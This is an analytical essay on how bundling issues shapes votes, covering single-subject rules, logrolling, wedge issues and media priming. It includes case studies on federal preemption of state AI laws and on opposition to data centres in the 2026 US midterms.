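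This may not matter much, since each voter got their preferred candidate for two offices out of three. But suppose a town is voting on a pool, a library and a park, and can afford only two. Three voters each want a different pair, and all of them think building all three would be ruinous. If each votes for the pair they want, every project passes 2 to 1 and the town gets the package they all like least.

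The effect of deciding issues together or apart depends on whether voters' preferences are separable. Cooter and Gilbert define a voter's preferences over two proposals as separable if the voter can decide how to vote on each without knowing whether the other will become law. Most people could do this for a proposal on vaccines and another on satellites. It is harder when one proposal would halve property tax rates and another would halve the property values used to calculate the tax. A voter who wants a tax cut but fears that two would wreck the budget has no safe way to vote. The freight bloc in the airport example has the same difficulty because it wants an airport only if night flights are allowed.

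Voting on issues separately is safer when voters have separable preferences, but it does not guarantee a package that most people like. The five voters in the first table can judge each issue independently, yet a majority of them prefers XXX to YYY, the package that separate votes produce.

A majority cycle can be seen as a package of answers that nobody chose. In the three-voter cycle among A, B and C, two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each comparison is a yes-or-no question, the majority answers yes to all three, which no voter with consistent preferences could do. Brams and colleagues prove that every majority cycle has this form.

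They also looked for the paradox in ballots that about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast in 1990. No voter had chosen the county's winning side on all 28 propositions, which is hardly surprising because there were about 268 million possible combinations.

Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot make a better test, because they allow only eight combinations of yes and no. The first and third measures passed and the second failed, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen. By comparison, 26 per cent had voted yes to all three and 25 per cent no to all three. We cannot tell from the ballots whether the mixed result was a reasonable limit on borrowing or an accident of counting the measures separately.

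With only two yes-or-no votes, the winning combination cannot be the least popular, but it can be the third most popular of the four. This happened in the House of Representatives in 1993, when President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement both passed, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both.

### When does vote trading help?

Legislators can avoid some of these results by logrolling, or trading votes for one another's proposals. Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* gives an example with three members and three policies. The numbers are each member's gain or loss if a policy passes.

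| Policy | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −3 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 20 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 20 |

In separate votes, every policy loses 2 to 1. If the members combine all three in one bill, each member gains 15 and the bill passes unanimously.

Members 1 and 2 can do better still by passing only A and B, which gives them 18 and 17. Member 3 then loses 5, but the total gain is still 30. Now suppose that member 3 would lose 20 from A and 30 from B, instead of 2 and 3. The same trade still benefits a majority, but it leaves the three members worse off by 15 in total.

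Member 3 would give up anything less than 50 to stop that trade, and member 2 would abandon it for anything more than 17, so any deal between those amounts would benefit both. Gilbert infers that trades do more harm where bargaining is difficult. This assumes that the losers have something to offer and that someone in the chamber represents them. Legislators may readily trade votes at the expense of people who do not elect any of them.

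Bargaining can also go on indefinitely. With the original numbers, member 3 can break up the deal on A and B by offering member 2 a bill containing B and C, which raises member 2's gain from 17 to 18. Member 1 can then offer member 3 a bill containing A and C, and member 2 can return to member 1 with A and B. A majority prefers each new bill to the one before it.

Trades that benefit both partners do not always benefit the legislature as a whole. In 1973 Riker and Brams showed that every member can have good reason to make each of their trades and still end up worse off after all the trades are made. For example, suppose each pair in a three-member legislature makes one trade that gives both partners 1 and takes 3 from the third member. Every member gains 2 from their own trades but loses 3 from the trade between the other two.

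Gilbert distinguishes trades from riders, unpopular provisions that pass because they are attached to a popular bill. A rider is roughly the reverse of a killer amendment, which sinks the bill it is attached to. Suppose seven of ten legislators gain 5 from a bill and lose 4 from a rider that the other three want. If the three control the committee that writes the bill, and nobody can amend it afterwards, the seven will accept both for a net gain of 1. They get nothing in return for accepting the rider, and would have been better off with the bill alone.

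### What counts as one subject?

Most American states try to prevent both practices with a single-subject rule. Nebraska's is typical: "No bill shall contain more than one subject", and the title must clearly express that subject. Gilbert counted 43 states with some version of the rule in 2006, two of which applied it only to spending bills. Many states also apply it to initiatives, which are laws that citizens propose by petition and vote on.

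Gilbert would let courts strike down riders but leave vote trades alone, because judges cannot tell which trades are harmful. His test is whether a provision would win a majority in a separate vote if all legislators kept their promises to one another. A traded provision passes because its supporters have secured the votes it needs by promising their own votes on other measures, whereas a rider fails.

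Cooter and Gilbert propose a stricter test for initiatives, since millions of voters cannot bargain as legislators can. They would separate proposals if most voters have separable preferences over them, and combine them otherwise. The test works well for the town, where voters would have rejected the ruinous package in a single vote on all three projects. But it would break up the bill containing A, B and C, even though every member gained from it.

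Hasen and Matsusaka (2010), in *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule*, press this objection with a similar example. They see no evidence that harmful packages are more common than useful ones. The rule's history also gives little support for the stricter test. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, examined 63 debates at state constitutional conventions and found that the rule's drafters were mainly worried about legislators trading favours for particular towns and companies, and about disorganised statute books. They were not trying to stop groups of voters from combining their demands on general policy.

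A more basic difficulty is that almost any two proposals belong to one subject if the description is broad enough. In the early 2000s, several states considered measures that banned both same-sex marriage and civil unions. A judge could treat these as two subjects, or as the single subject of relationships. California's highest court allowed an initiative on gang crime, repeat offenders and juvenile justice because it saw a single problem of violent crime by juveniles and gangs. In Florida, Justice Kogan complained that his court's test, "oneness", was "in the eye of the beholder" and changed whenever new judges arrived.

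Choosing the description is therefore a framing decision that can determine whether the public votes at all. Cooter and Gilbert's test moves the decision from judges to voters, but someone still has to ask the voters whether two proposals depend on each other. Hasen and Matsusaka point out that the wording of a poll could change the answer. Campaigners would also have reason to advertise that marriage and civil unions are the "same issue".

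Judges' votes suggest that this freedom matters. Hasen and Matsusaka studied 765 votes in 154 single-subject cases from 1997 to 2006. They classified judges by party and most initiatives as liberal or conservative, and then compared how often judges upheld initiatives they would probably like or dislike. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011) gives the results:

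| How courts apply the rule | Upheld when judge probably agreed (%) | Upheld when judge probably disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2 | 41.1 |
| Leniently (California, Washington) | 88.3 | 80.6 |

A judge's party only roughly indicates their opinion of a particular initiative, and five states are too few to show that strict enforcement caused the difference. Still, a 42-point gap is hard to explain if judges were only counting the subjects in each initiative.

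Judges do seem to count subjects as well. *Does Law Matter?* (Gilbert 2011) used surveys to measure how many subjects each proposition contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. Ideology also predicted their votes, especially when the law was unclear or the proposition was politically prominent. The two studies are fairly consistent. Judges probably agree about clear cases, such as a measure that combines the death penalty with spotted owls, and rely more on their politics when a case is close.

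### Preemption of state AI laws

The US Constitution has no single-subject rule, so a large bill in Congress can carry a proposal that might fail alone. Supporters of preemption (here, a federal law blocking state AI laws) have tried this more than once. In 2025 they put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Gilbert's test depends on how a provision would do in a separate vote, and the Senate held one on the moratorium. The moratorium failed, which makes it look like a rider. But opposition to preemption was probably weaker than the margin suggests, because supporters of a provision that is certain to lose have little reason to go on record for it.

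By November Republican lawmakers were trying again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they hoped to use the annual defence bill, but that attempt failed too. It would have forced opponents to choose between accepting preemption and voting against a bill for the armed forces.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), the order worried officials in California, which had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. An executive order does not need a majority in Congress, but it may not have the legal force of a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws and has opposed every federal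 attempt at preemption since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026 as part of a draft law on AI itself. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the draft's sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have extended a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law until 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

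Cooter and Gilbert designed their test for initiatives, but it also helps distinguish these packages. Many legislators might accept preemption only if adequate federal rules replaced the state ones. Their preferences over the two are inseparable, so it makes sense to put both in one bill. Few would need to know whether state AI laws would be preempted before deciding about defence or sharing cybersecurity information. Someone who wanted to keep either of those packages together could still describe it as a national security bill.

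By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, including a revised bill from Trahan. None had become law, and according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none would override stronger state laws. Members could support any of them without giving up their own state's rules.

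## Do wedge issues move cross-pressured voters?

Elections bundle issues, so voters who disagree with their party on one issue must decide whether to stay or leave. In *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), the political scientists D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields argue that American presidential campaigns look for these voters and try to make the disagreement affect their votes. Their opening example is the 2004 Democratic convention, where Ron Reagan, the son of a Republican president, praised stem cell research in a speech aimed at the many Republicans who supported it.

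Scholars had mostly used "cross-pressure" for conflicts between a voter's party and social group. For Hillygus and Shields, voters are cross-pressured when they disagree with their party on an issue they personally care about, as a Republican who supports abortion rights might. The opposing campaign tries to convince such voters that their own party's candidate will ignore the issue or make things worse, so it uses rhetoric as well as heresthetic.

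The number of cross-pressured voters depends on how strictly they are defined. According to a review of the book on the political science site Good Authority, nearly all partisans disagree with their party about something. Endres and Panagopoulos, in *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior*, cite the book's finding that 67 per cent of partisans in 2004 disagreed with their party on at least one issue they considered important. But the University of Arkansas's *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests* puts persuadable partisans at only about 25 per cent of voters, with independents adding another 9 per cent. Many of the 67 per cent probably had several other reasons to stay with their party.

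### How campaigns target them

A wedge issue can also drive away a party's own supporters, as R found when one of them hated the airport. Campaigns reduce this risk by raising the issue only with people it is likely to attract. Hillygus and Shields found almost no wedge issues in mass advertising but more in direct mail, and the independents and weak partisans who defect most easily were the most likely to receive it.

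Richard Nixon's opposition to school busing in 1972 was meant to appeal to the South, but he had to campaign on much the same message in Michigan. By 2004 George W. Bush's campaign was dividing Michigan's voters into dozens of groups, including "terrorism and health care Democrats", and telling different groups that different issues were Bush's top priority. This makes it hard to say what Bush's voters had jointly asked for, even if each voter knew exactly what they wanted.

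### Do they defect?

In 2000 and 2004, cross-pressured partisans were more likely than others to start the campaign undecided, change their minds, decide late and vote for the other party. Defections were more common in battleground states and after conventions and debates, which suggests that campaigning encouraged them.

Nixon's "Southern Strategy" provides further evidence. After he retreated from his early support for civil rights, disagreement with their party over race became a better predictor of which white Democrats would defect. When Republicans later turned to abortion and gay rights, disagreement on moral issues also became a better predictor of defection. This pattern is hard to explain if campaigns had no influence on which disagreements mattered, although the parties' positions were also changing.

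Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million voters in 16 battleground states switched to the opposing party in 2004, when Bush's margin across those states was only 200,000. That total does not show whether switching decided the result, because voters switched in both directions. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so Bush's whole margin could have come from 1.45 million people moving towards him and 1.35 million moving away. Equal numbers would have cancelled out. Good Authority points out that the book does not separate the two groups. Some of the switchers may also have been judging Bush's record or the candidates' personalities.

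Most partisans still voted for their party's candidate. In the 2004 exit poll, 89 per cent of Democrats voted for John Kerry and 93 per cent of Republicans for Bush. Loyalty was about as high in battleground states as elsewhere, perhaps because campaigns there were also working to keep their own supporters.

### An experiment in Kentucky

Hillygus and Shields had tested defection experimentally, but with hypothetical candidates. Endres and Panagopoulos studied it in the 2015 election for governor of Kentucky. The Democrat, Jack Conway, wanted to keep the state's health insurance exchange, Kynect, and the Republican, Matt Bevin, wanted to abolish it. An automated telephone survey of 23,848 registered voters identified 3,174 partisans who disagreed with their own party's candidate about Kynect.

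All of them received a phone call or postcard that encouraged them to vote and described Kynect as an important issue. For a randomly chosen group, the message also gave the two candidates' positions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of learning where candidates stand, not the effect of raising an issue that voters had been ignoring.

Among people who heard the positions by telephone, the share planning to vote for the other party rose by 7.8 percentage points. After the election, the difference in reported defection was only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The postcards had no clear effect on defection.

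Official records suggest that some of these voters stayed at home instead. Turnout was 2.8 points lower among those who had heard the positions, and the gap was 8.1 points among respondents whose age and sex matched the voter file. Endres and Panagopoulos had not planned the analysis that produced the larger figure, and they describe the evidence as mixed. If the effect is real, a wedge issue can hurt a party even if none of its supporters switch. A supporter who stays at home reduces the party's margin by one vote, half as much as one who switches.

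### What happens when an issue suddenly matters more?

The financial crisis made the economy more prominent in 2008 than most campaigns could make any issue. In a Gallup poll just before the year's first nominating contest, 29 per cent of Americans named the Iraq war as the country's most important problem and 13 per cent named the economy. By November nearly 60 per cent named the economy. Hillygus and Henderson (2010), in *Political Issues and the Dynamics of Vote Choice in 2008*, used repeated interviews with the same people, including interviews just before and after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

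Only 16 per cent of voters changed their minds between early September 2008 and the election, including undecided people who made a choice. Barack Obama attracted 6 per cent of John McCain's supporters and lost fewer than 1 per cent of his own. This shift was small for such a large shock, but it could decide a close election, and another team of researchers concluded that McCain would have won without the financial crisis.

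Nearly all voters want a strong economy and mainly disagree about who can deliver it, so the economy is not a typical wedge issue. The case is better evidence that most voters had already decided by September than that wedge issues are weak.

Cross-pressured voters can also resolve the conflict by adopting their party's view. Voter 2, for example, might decide that the airport was a bad idea. This makes surveys hard to interpret, since agreement between a voter and a candidate may be a result of the vote rather than its cause. Hillygus and Henderson dealt with part of the problem by recording opinions before either party had chosen its nominee. Views on social issues still predicted votes in November. But people had known the parties' general positions for years, and may have adopted their party's positions much earlier.

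Party loyalty is even harder to change than a single vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) found in survey and field experiments that typical campaign messages did not change which party Americans identified with. They then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as their own party causing an economic collapse. Only 12 per cent of partisans thought they would switch parties, compared with 5 per cent in a control group. Someone can vote for the other side once without switching parties, so these results count more against claims that wedge issues realign the electorate than against claims that they swing an election.

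### Which parties raise wedge issues?

Minority parties should have the most to gain from wedge issues. In *Cracks in the Opposition*, Jeong, Miller and colleagues (2011) argue that majorities are unstable when there are two issue dimensions, because a minority can then always offer pivotal members something they like better. They apply the argument to immigration, which could divide the pro-business and socially conservative wings of Ronald Reagan's coalition.

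Like Riker's theory, this one cannot explain why a majority breaks up when it does. A wedge issue also doesn't have to come from the rival party. President Kennedy tried to play down race, but pressure from the civil rights movement led the Democrats to sponsor the Civil Rights Act, and many white southerners became open to voting Republican.

In countries with coalition governments, some opposition parties have good reason not to raise an issue that splits the government, because they may need one of the governing parties as a partner after the next election. Van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt (2014) tested this in *Exploiting the cracks* with expert ratings of 215 parties in 14 Western European countries from 1984 to 2010. They looked at European integration, which fits poorly on the left-right scale and has divided many large parties internally.

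Only parties that had never been in government exploited divisions over Europe inside the governing parties, but opposition parties that regularly entered coalitions did not. Denmark's mainstream right similarly avoided making an issue of immigration while it governed with the Social Liberals, although campaigning on it might have won votes. Riker's rule that losers raise new issues therefore needs qualifying, since a party that expects to govern soon may prefer to wait. By campaigning hard on Europe, a party that has never governed may also help cause the divisions it exploits.

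### Why wasn't AI a wedge issue by 2024?

Artificial intelligence hardly featured in party platforms in Europe or the United States in 2024, though it might seem a natural wedge issue because it could make some people richer and put others out of work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation through an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

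Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. An optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two. In the control group, who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three online petitions with similar messages. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points:

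| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The statements mostly weakened people's earlier opinions. For example, the optimistic one reduced support for intervention among pessimists, while the pessimistic one made optimists worry more about jobs. About 3 per cent of participants signed a petition, and just over half of them chose the balanced one. In a follow-up about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

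They conclude that parties had little to gain from AI because talking about it moved people towards the middle and made them less willing to act. They add that parties did not know whom to target, since nobody could say who the long-term winners and losers would be. This second explanation is more convincing. The pessimistic statement, the one a party would use to attack AI, did not make people less willing to sign. And responses to a fictitious politician cannot show what happens when a party that voters already support or dislike takes a side.

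### Did data centres divide Republicans?

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, gave voters something more concrete to oppose. In August 2026 researchers at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65 per cent opposed building one in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28 per cent of respondents mentioned environmental damage and 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life.

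Data centres divided Republicans more than Democrats, as a wedge issue should, with Republicans split almost in half. Many Republican voters also disagreed with their leaders. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, although the parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. President Trump wrote in August that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

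Local ballot measures let people vote on the issue without choosing a party. In November voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. One of the measures, in Kansas, was about battery storage. These votes probably took place where opponents had already organised, so the results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the polls are.

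### Did the issue change votes?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important one. Most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

Opponents of a local data centre would have leaned Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans opposed one at the rates found in the Massachusetts poll, and all voted for their own party, there would be 128 opponents, of whom 76, or 59 per cent, would vote Democratic.

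Other evidence is also ambiguous. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters called data centres the country's most important issue. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that voters mainly feared higher electricity bills, and that many more named the cost of living as the top issue. That is plausible, and if so, Democrats might have won the same votes by talking only about bills.

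Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could not distinguish themselves. If so, the issue's salience no longer mattered, as when L came out in favour of the airport. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to try the issue.

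Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI enthusiasts. This means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won were also enthusiasts. The size of the Democratic victory makes any single cause hard to isolate. Three days after the election, with some states still counting, Aronoff (2026) put the Democrats at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* and called the result the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

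The best evidence that the issue helped Democrats comes from polling for Climate Power, an advocacy group. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), neither party had an advantage on data centres among battleground voters in August, but Democrats led by 21 points on Election Day. Yet people who have decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may then start to trust the party on data centres. The Massachusetts researchers say only that Republicans' links to the AI industry "may have contributed" to their defeat, and the evidence supports little more than that. A survey that followed the same voters through the year, like the one from 2008, could show whether opponents of data centres moved towards the Democrats more than other people did.

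### Did someone introduce it strategically?

Democrats campaigned on AI data centres. Advertisements mentioning them cost $311 million across 137 races, of which Democrats paid $234 million and Republicans $71 million, according to figures that Climate Power took from the tracking firm AdImpact. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Senator Darlene Graham, "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs. Andrews won, as did Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who blamed Senator Jon Husted for giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires.

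*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs funded by the AI industry. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One network, Leading the Future, has OpenAI's president among its funders. The other, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

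By late October, the committees had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. These totals do not show whether the committees' advertisements mentioned AI, since a group concerned with one issue can attack a candidate over another. They therefore cannot show whether the industry tried to change what the election was about, though any attempt to keep data centres off the agenda failed.

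None of this shows that Democratic strategists introduced the issue. By May, Gallup had found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their community. In August, neither party had an advantage on the issue, according to Climate Power's polling. Public opposition seems to have come before the Democrats' advantage, much as petitions against slavery came before Wilmot's amendment. Democratic candidates may simply have agreed with the three-quarters of their own voters who were opposed. Campaign memos from early 2026 that compared data centres with other ways to split the Republicans would be much better evidence of a plan.

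## Can campaigns and media choose which issues voters weigh?

Democrats advertised heavily on data centres in 2026, but the polls cannot show whether the ads made voters care more about the issue. The spatial model cannot settle this either, because it shows how R gains when the airport's weight w rises but not what could make w rise.

Drawing attention to an issue can have two effects. Agenda setting changes which problems people call important. Priming raises the issue's salience weight, which is how much it counts when people judge a politician. R needs priming, because a voter can call pollution a grave problem and still vote based on taxes. Robison, in *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, describes the evidence that people vote more on issues they call important as "highly mixed", and finds little sign that they know more about where candidates stand on those issues.

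### Editing the evening news

In the 1940s, social scientists who feared propaganda found to their surprise that it seldom changed anyone's mind. Later researchers suspected that the press had more power over which issues people thought about than over their opinions. Some surveys found that voters worried most about the problems the news covered most, but editors might have been covering what already worried people.

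In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) avoided this problem by editing the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to spend six days in what was supposedly a study of how people evaluate news programmes. On four of those days, small groups watched what they took to be a recording of the previous evening's ABC or NBC news. The researchers had replaced some stories in the middle with real ones from an archive.

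In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weak American defences and 15 people saw none. In the second, three months later, groups of 14 or 15 people saw 15 to 21 minutes of stories on defence, pollution or inflation. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on the first day and another a day after the last broadcast.

The stories affected which problems people called important. In the first experiment, viewers of the defence stories moved defence from sixth to second among eight national problems. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second. Inflation's rank didn't change, probably because viewers had already given it 18.5 points out of 20.

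Iyengar and colleagues looked for priming by correlating viewers' ratings of President Jimmy Carter on each problem with their ratings of his overall performance, holding party loyalty constant. A higher correlation suggests that the problem counted for more in the overall rating.

| Problem | Correlation when news stressed it | Correlation when news neglected it | Implied rise in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
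| Defence (first experiment) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.8 times |
| Defence (second experiment) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 3.0 times |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.8 times |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 1.9 times |

The last column is a rough conversion. Suppose the overall rating equals w times the issue rating plus everything else, where the issue rating and everything else are unrelated and vary equally. The correlation is then r = w/√(1 + w²), so w = r/√(1 − r²). By this conversion, the edited news doubled or tripled the weight of an issue. In the British estimates by Adams and colleagues, even a fourfold increase in an issue's weight typically moved vote shares by only two to five points.

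The groups were also tiny. By a standard test, only the difference between 0.88 and 0.53 is larger than chance would easily produce. When viewers in the first experiment judged Carter's competence rather than his overall performance, the correlation was 0.58 without the defence stories and 0.03 with them, the opposite of the expected effect. Carter had also lost the election before either experiment began, so neither could test whether the stories changed votes.

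Viewers who knew more about politics argued with the stories more, and those who argued more shifted less. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later combined a larger series of such experiments with opinion surveys and again concluded that extended coverage makes an issue more important to viewers.

### The Iran-Contra disclosure

In November 1986 the public learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Interviewers for the National Election Study were halfway through a survey at the time. Krosnick and Kinder (1990), in *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming*, used this timing for a test outside the laboratory, comparing people who answered before the news with people who answered after it.

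Opinions about intervention in Central America counted for more in judgments of Reagan after the disclosure. The change was larger among people who knew little about politics, and larger for judgments of Reagan's overall performance than of his character. This is better evidence than experiments on a few dozen volunteers in a Yale office. But the scandal also told people something new about what Reagan's government had done, so some of them may have changed their beliefs as well as how much weight they gave the issue. And because different people answered before and after, we can't tell from the survey who changed or how.

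### Did voters change their votes or their opinions?

Suppose 100 voters split evenly over the airport and evenly between L and R, and their opinions on the airport are unrelated to their votes. R then campaigns on the airport.

| Opinion of airport | R voters before | L voters before | R voters after | L voters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Against | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 |

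The correlation between opinion and vote has risen from 0 to 0.4. Two quite different processes could have produced the same table:

- **Priming:** ten airport supporters leave L for R, and ten opponents leave R for L.
- **Opinion change:** everyone keeps the same vote. Ten R voters who opposed the airport come round to it, and ten L voters who wanted it turn against it.

Researchers can distinguish priming from opinion change with a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Among the 50 people who favoured the airport at the start, R's share rises from 50 to 70 per cent under priming but stays at 50 under opinion change. The difference matters to R because priming can change votes. The switches cancel out in this example, but if only L's ten deserters had moved, R would have won 60 to 40. R gains no votes if people merely adjust their opinions to suit their party.

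*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used panel data to test four supposed cases of priming and found little evidence of it. Instead, the campaign or the news taught some people where the parties or candidates stood, and those people often adopted their own side's position. In the 2000 election, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security (public pension) money in the stock market. *It Feels Like We're Thinking* (Achen and Bartels 2006) summarises Lenz's earlier work on this case, which found that people who liked the idea did not become more likely to support Bush after learning the candidates' positions, while people who already supported Bush became more likely to like the idea after learning them.

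Following one's party like this can be reasonable. Achen and Bartels model it as inference. If a party has usually been right in a voter's view, its position on an unfamiliar issue is evidence of what the voter would think after studying it. In their model, someone who knows only that an issue divides the parties relies almost entirely on party loyalty to form an opinion.

### Replies to Lenz

Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, objects that Lenz largely left out people who did not name a major-party choice in every interview. When Matthews included them, data from six national elections showed clear issue priming. The objection is serious because Hillygus and Shields found that cross-pressured partisans were more likely than others to start a campaign undecided, so leaving out undecided voters removes many of the people a wedge issue is most likely to move. If ten airport supporters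 begin undecided and end up with R, an analysis restricted to people who always named a party would miss all ten.

In *Priming Under Fire*, Hart and Middleton (2014) tested a related worry, that people who already like a president conclude that he is handling the issue in the news well. Their survey experiment found instead that approval on the issue drove overall approval.

That result concerns a president's performance, while Lenz's critique is mainly about policy positions. The two sides are closer than they look, because according to the publisher's summary of a later book by Lenz, *Follow the Leader?*, citizens do judge politicians on performance, and policy matters much less. The case for priming seems fairly secure for performance questions, such as whether Carter ran the armed forces well, and more doubtful for policy questions, such as whether to build an airport. This is a problem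 for R, because wedge issues are usually policy questions.

Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, predicts that attention to an issue will prime opinions that people hold firmly and change those they hold loosely. Voter 2, who badly wanted the airport from the start, is therefore a good target for priming. Somebody who first heard of the airport last week will probably adopt their party's position. If Tesler is right, the best wedge is an issue that voters already have firm opinions about but that is new to the parties, as slavery was by the 1840s.

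The original television result has not always been replicated. Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017), in *Media Priming Effect*, repeated one of Iyengar's experiments with Japanese undergraduates, using news about moving US bases in Okinawa, and found no statistically significant priming. They had fixed their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. They suggest the effect may depend on the media or the population.

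Selective reporting is another reason to expect smaller effects. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) point out in *Big if true* that when researchers report or emphasise only statistically significant results, the published effects are too large on average. The problem is worst in very small studies, such as those with groups of 13 to 15, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

Their main target, though, is a different kind of "priming", in which a stimulus almost unrelated to politics supposedly changes how people vote. According to one study, a small picture of an American flag in the corner of a survey raised support for Republicans for up to eight months. News about weak defences, by contrast, is at least relevant to a president's record on defence. Lasting effects are still hard to produce. Gelman and colleagues note that even intensive canvassing usually moves opinions by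 less than a tenth of a standard deviation after a few days, and the AI statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had no lasting effect on policy preferences.

### Which themes should each side talk about?

In a campaign, unlike in the television experiments, both sides compete for attention. Riker drew his theory of how they do this from the fight over ratifying the US Constitution in 1787–88, the subject of his posthumous book *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996). According to his dominance principle, a side that is winning the argument on a theme keeps using it, and the other side drops it. According to his dispersion principle, both sides drop a theme when neither is winning on it.

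The two principles together imply that rivals should never discuss the same theme for long. If R is winning on the airport, L should talk about taxes. The ratification campaign fits this pattern reasonably well. In Riker's account, the Constitution's supporters campaigned against the crisis they saw in the existing system, and its opponents campaigned against the proposed reforms.

A fair test of the dominance principle needs a separate measure of who is ahead on each theme, such as polling, which nobody had in 1788. Tulis points out that Riker assumed partisans were already using the best strategy, which would leave a political scientist no advice to give them. The assumption also makes the principle nearly impossible to refute, because it implies that any theme a side keeps using works. Tulis cites two political scientists, Michael Gillespie and Michael Lienesch, who think the strident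 newspaper campaign by the Constitution's supporters hurt their cause in four states and almost led to the Constitution's defeat.

Issue ownership is a similar idea about parties' reputations. Voters may trust one party more on defence and another on health care, whatever they currently propose, so each party does best by talking about the issues it "owns". Körösényi connects Riker's work with the saliency theory of Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie, in which parties compete mainly by stressing different issues.

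### Rivals often discuss the same issues

Sigelman and Buell (2004), in *Avoidance or Engagement?*, tested this on a large collection of statements by US presidential candidates and their spokespeople from 1960 to 2000, and found that the two sides usually emphasised much the same issues. Kaplan, Park and Ridout (2006), in *An Examination of Issue Convergence in Candidate Television Advertising*, likewise found more dialogue in Senate advertisements from 1998 to 2002 than earlier research had indicated.

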